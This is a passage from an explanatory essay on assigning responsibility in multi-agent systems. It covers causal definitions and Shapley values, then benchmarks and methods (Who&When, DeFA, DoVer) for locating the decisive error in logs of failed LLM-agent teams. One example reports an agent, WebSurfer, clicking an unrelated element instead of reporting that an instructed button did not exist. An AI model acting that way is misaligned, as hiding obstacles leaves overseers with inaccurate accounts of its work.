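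Their alternative, average participation, takes what each group could have gained, divides it equally among the members who matter to at least one group, and averages over all the groups. In the file-format example, B's blame falls from 2 points to 1 when B adapts to A. But much of the loss goes unassigned. After B adapts, A and B each get 1 point of blame, though the team has lost 6.

All of these methods assess how well the agents' strategies do on average. In a later paper, *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, the same researchers, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), study single events in settings where each agent sees only part of the situation. In one example, a bodyguard can put an antidote in either the victim's water or wine. An assassin watches, then poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The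 bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies.

Halpern and Pearl's definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death, because an antidote in the wine would have worked if the poison had still gone into the wine. But if the antidote had been in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore revise the definition to account for what each agent knew when it acted. In their version, only the assassin's action is a cause.

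They also change the measure of responsibility. Suppose an assassin poisons a victim's water, and would have poisoned it a moment later if it hadn't been poisoned already. Under Chockler and Halpern's formula, this assassin's responsibility is 1/2, while an assassin who planned no second attempt gets 1. It seems wrong that being more determined to kill should halve someone's responsibility. The new measure gives both assassins 1.

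These cases also arise outside philosophers' examples. When simulations of the card game Goofspiel were corrected for such problems, the largest total change in the players' degrees of responsibility was between 50 and 112 per cent, depending on the measure. The calculations also needed an extra assumption about chance, because even if we know the probability of every event, we don't know how chance events would have turned out if somebody had acted differently.

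Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, work with probabilities directly. In their example, two cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, which makes a crash certain. Because a braking car might still fail to stop, the probability of a crash would have been 0.2 if only car 1 had braked, 0.6 if only car 2 had, and 0.12 if both had. Braking by both cars would therefore have reduced the probability by 0.88. The Shapley value splits this reduction between the cars, giving car 1 a responsibility of 0.64 and car 2 a responsibility of 0.24. Car 1 gets more because its braking would have been more likely to prevent the crash.

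These numbers measure how much risk each car's strategy added. If car 2 had braked, car 1's responsibility would be 0.48 and car 2's would be 0, whether car 2 then skidded into the junction or stopped in time. The method therefore compares strategies well but doesn't account for what happened on the road.

### Finding the mistake in a log

When a team of language-model agents fails, its developers usually have a long log of messages and want to know where the team went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this task called Who&When, which contains 184 failures from 127 teams. For each failure, a program has to name the agent responsible and the step where that agent made the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success.

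*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these failures. The task was to count the films that appeared on two top-ten lists. At step 12, an agent called WebSurfer retrieved a ranking. The decisive error came at step 16, when another agent overlooked one of the films in that ranking, but the wrong answer didn't appear until step 19, when the team answered five instead of six.

Choosing the earliest error is a convention. Suppose a report contains two unrelated mistakes, either of which would make the client reject it. Who&When's definition assigns responsibility to the first, on the assumption that the later steps go correctly once that mistake is fixed. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each mistake a responsibility of 1/2.

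The first results were poor. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o read the logs in several ways. When it read the whole log at once, it named the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time on average. It found the right step more often when it read the log one message at a time, but still only in 14.2 per cent of cases. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, every method almost never found the right step.

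DeFA has the best overall results so far. It identifies the right agent in 72.3 per cent of the failures and the exact step in 52.7 per cent. It first maps which steps used information from which earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. The same model found the exact step only 17.9 per cent of the time when given the whole log at once, so most of the improvement in finding the step comes from DeFA's method. But the simpler approach got within three steps of the error 68.5 per cent of the time, compared with 71.7 per cent for DeFA.

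Finding the step responsible for a failure is still difficult in long logs. The best method in Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, found it in 58.7 per cent of failures by automatically designed teams, whose logs have at most ten steps, but in only 31.0 per cent of failures by a hand-designed team with much longer logs. The same comparison includes a method that combines Shapley values with causal inference, from *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). It identified the right agent in 51.1 per cent of all the failures and the right step in 30.4 per cent, well behind the leading methods.

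A method can name the right agent by picking the one that usually makes the mistakes. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o named the right agent in about 60 per cent of the hand-designed team's failures but the right step in only 7 per cent. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested a simple program that checks for error messages, repetition and drift from the task. On the same team's logs, the program named the right agent in 65.5 per cent of cases and GPT-4o did so in 50 per cent.

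The benchmark's answers are also uncertain. Three experts spent 84 hours on them, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own answers. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the failures and found the official answer doubtful in 14. Some teams of agents had made several attempts, each with its own mistake. In one case, the Orchestrator told WebSurfer to click on a button that didn't exist, and WebSurfer clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. GPT-5 agreed with the official answer in 53 per cent of the clear cases but only 7 per cent of the doubtful ones. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses such disagreements with a benchmark that accepts more than one expert view of a failure.

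A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, doesn't rely on experts to guess the cause of a failure. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed, which gave them 12,326 failures with known causes. On a sample of 300, DeFA found the exact step 80.3 per cent of the time. It scored this well partly because the benchmark's answers are more reliable, but an inserted error may also be easier to spot than one an agent makes by itself.

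### Rerunning the team from the mistake

Ma and colleagues' system, DoVer, tests a diagnosis by experiment. It divides the log of a failed run into separate attempts and has a language model suggest what went wrong in each. It then rewrites the suspected instruction or plan, keeps everything before that point, and reruns the team from there, three times for each edit.

The edited reruns succeeded 17.6 per cent of the time on tasks from Who&When, 27.5 per cent on an easier set of questions, and 49.0 per cent on maths problems. On 26 of the failed Who&When tasks, Ma and colleagues also tried letting the system criticise and revise its final answer, but this fixed none of them.

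A diagnosis counted as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeeded, and as refuted if the agents followed the new instructions but made little or no progress. In one refuted case, the diagnosis was that WebSurfer had failed to find a file. DoVer told it to open the file, which it had already done, and the team failed again. For the Who&When tasks, about 16 per cent of diagnoses were validated, 18 per cent refuted, and over 60 per cent inconclusive, mostly because the agents didn't or couldn't follow the new instructions.

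A successful rerun shows that the edit was enough to repair the run. It doesn't show that the edited message was the original mistake. Ma and colleagues found that several edits could each make the same task succeed. In the report-writing team, telling C to check the figures might fix an error that A had introduced.

Language models also vary from run to run, so a team may succeed the second time even without the edit. To credit the edit, an engineer needs to know how often the team succeeds from the same point when nothing is changed. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) makes this kind of comparison by having the agent redo a step many times and measuring how the chances of each outcome shift. It uses Shapley values for steps that interact.

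### What the agent knew

An agent can cause a failure without deserving blame for it. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a doctor whose treatment kills a patient. The doctor's degree of responsibility may be 1 even if the doctor could not have known that the drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which is the responsibility an agent should have expected to bear, given what it knew before acting. In legal cases, what the agent ought to have known may matter more than what it did know.

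In another of their examples, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Responsibility in this sense is still not moral blame, as Chockler and Halpern acknowledge, because it ignores the agent's intentions and alternatives. President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but to judge his decision morally we would also have to consider the alternatives and their likely results.

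Qi and colleagues argue that an agent can be responsible for an outcome even when doing what it should have done would not have changed it. They consider an AI system that decides cases itself when it is confident and passes the rest to a person. Suppose it makes a mistake in a case it didn't pass on, and the person would have made the same mistake. Qi and colleagues still hold the system and the designers of its referral rule responsible, because the system should have allowed for the possibility that a person could help.

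They also object that under the Shapley value, an agent that does more of the work may get more of the blame. WebSurfer made more of the decisive errors than any other agent in Who&When's hand-designed team, but the team relied on it for everything that involved the web. When Ma and colleagues examined DoVer's inconclusive cases, they found that WebSurfer couldn't read PDFs or jump to the bottom of a page. After they fixed both problems, DoVer rescued three tasks it had failed to rescue before. WebSurfer got stuck in those cases, but it could hardly have done better with the tools its designers had given it.
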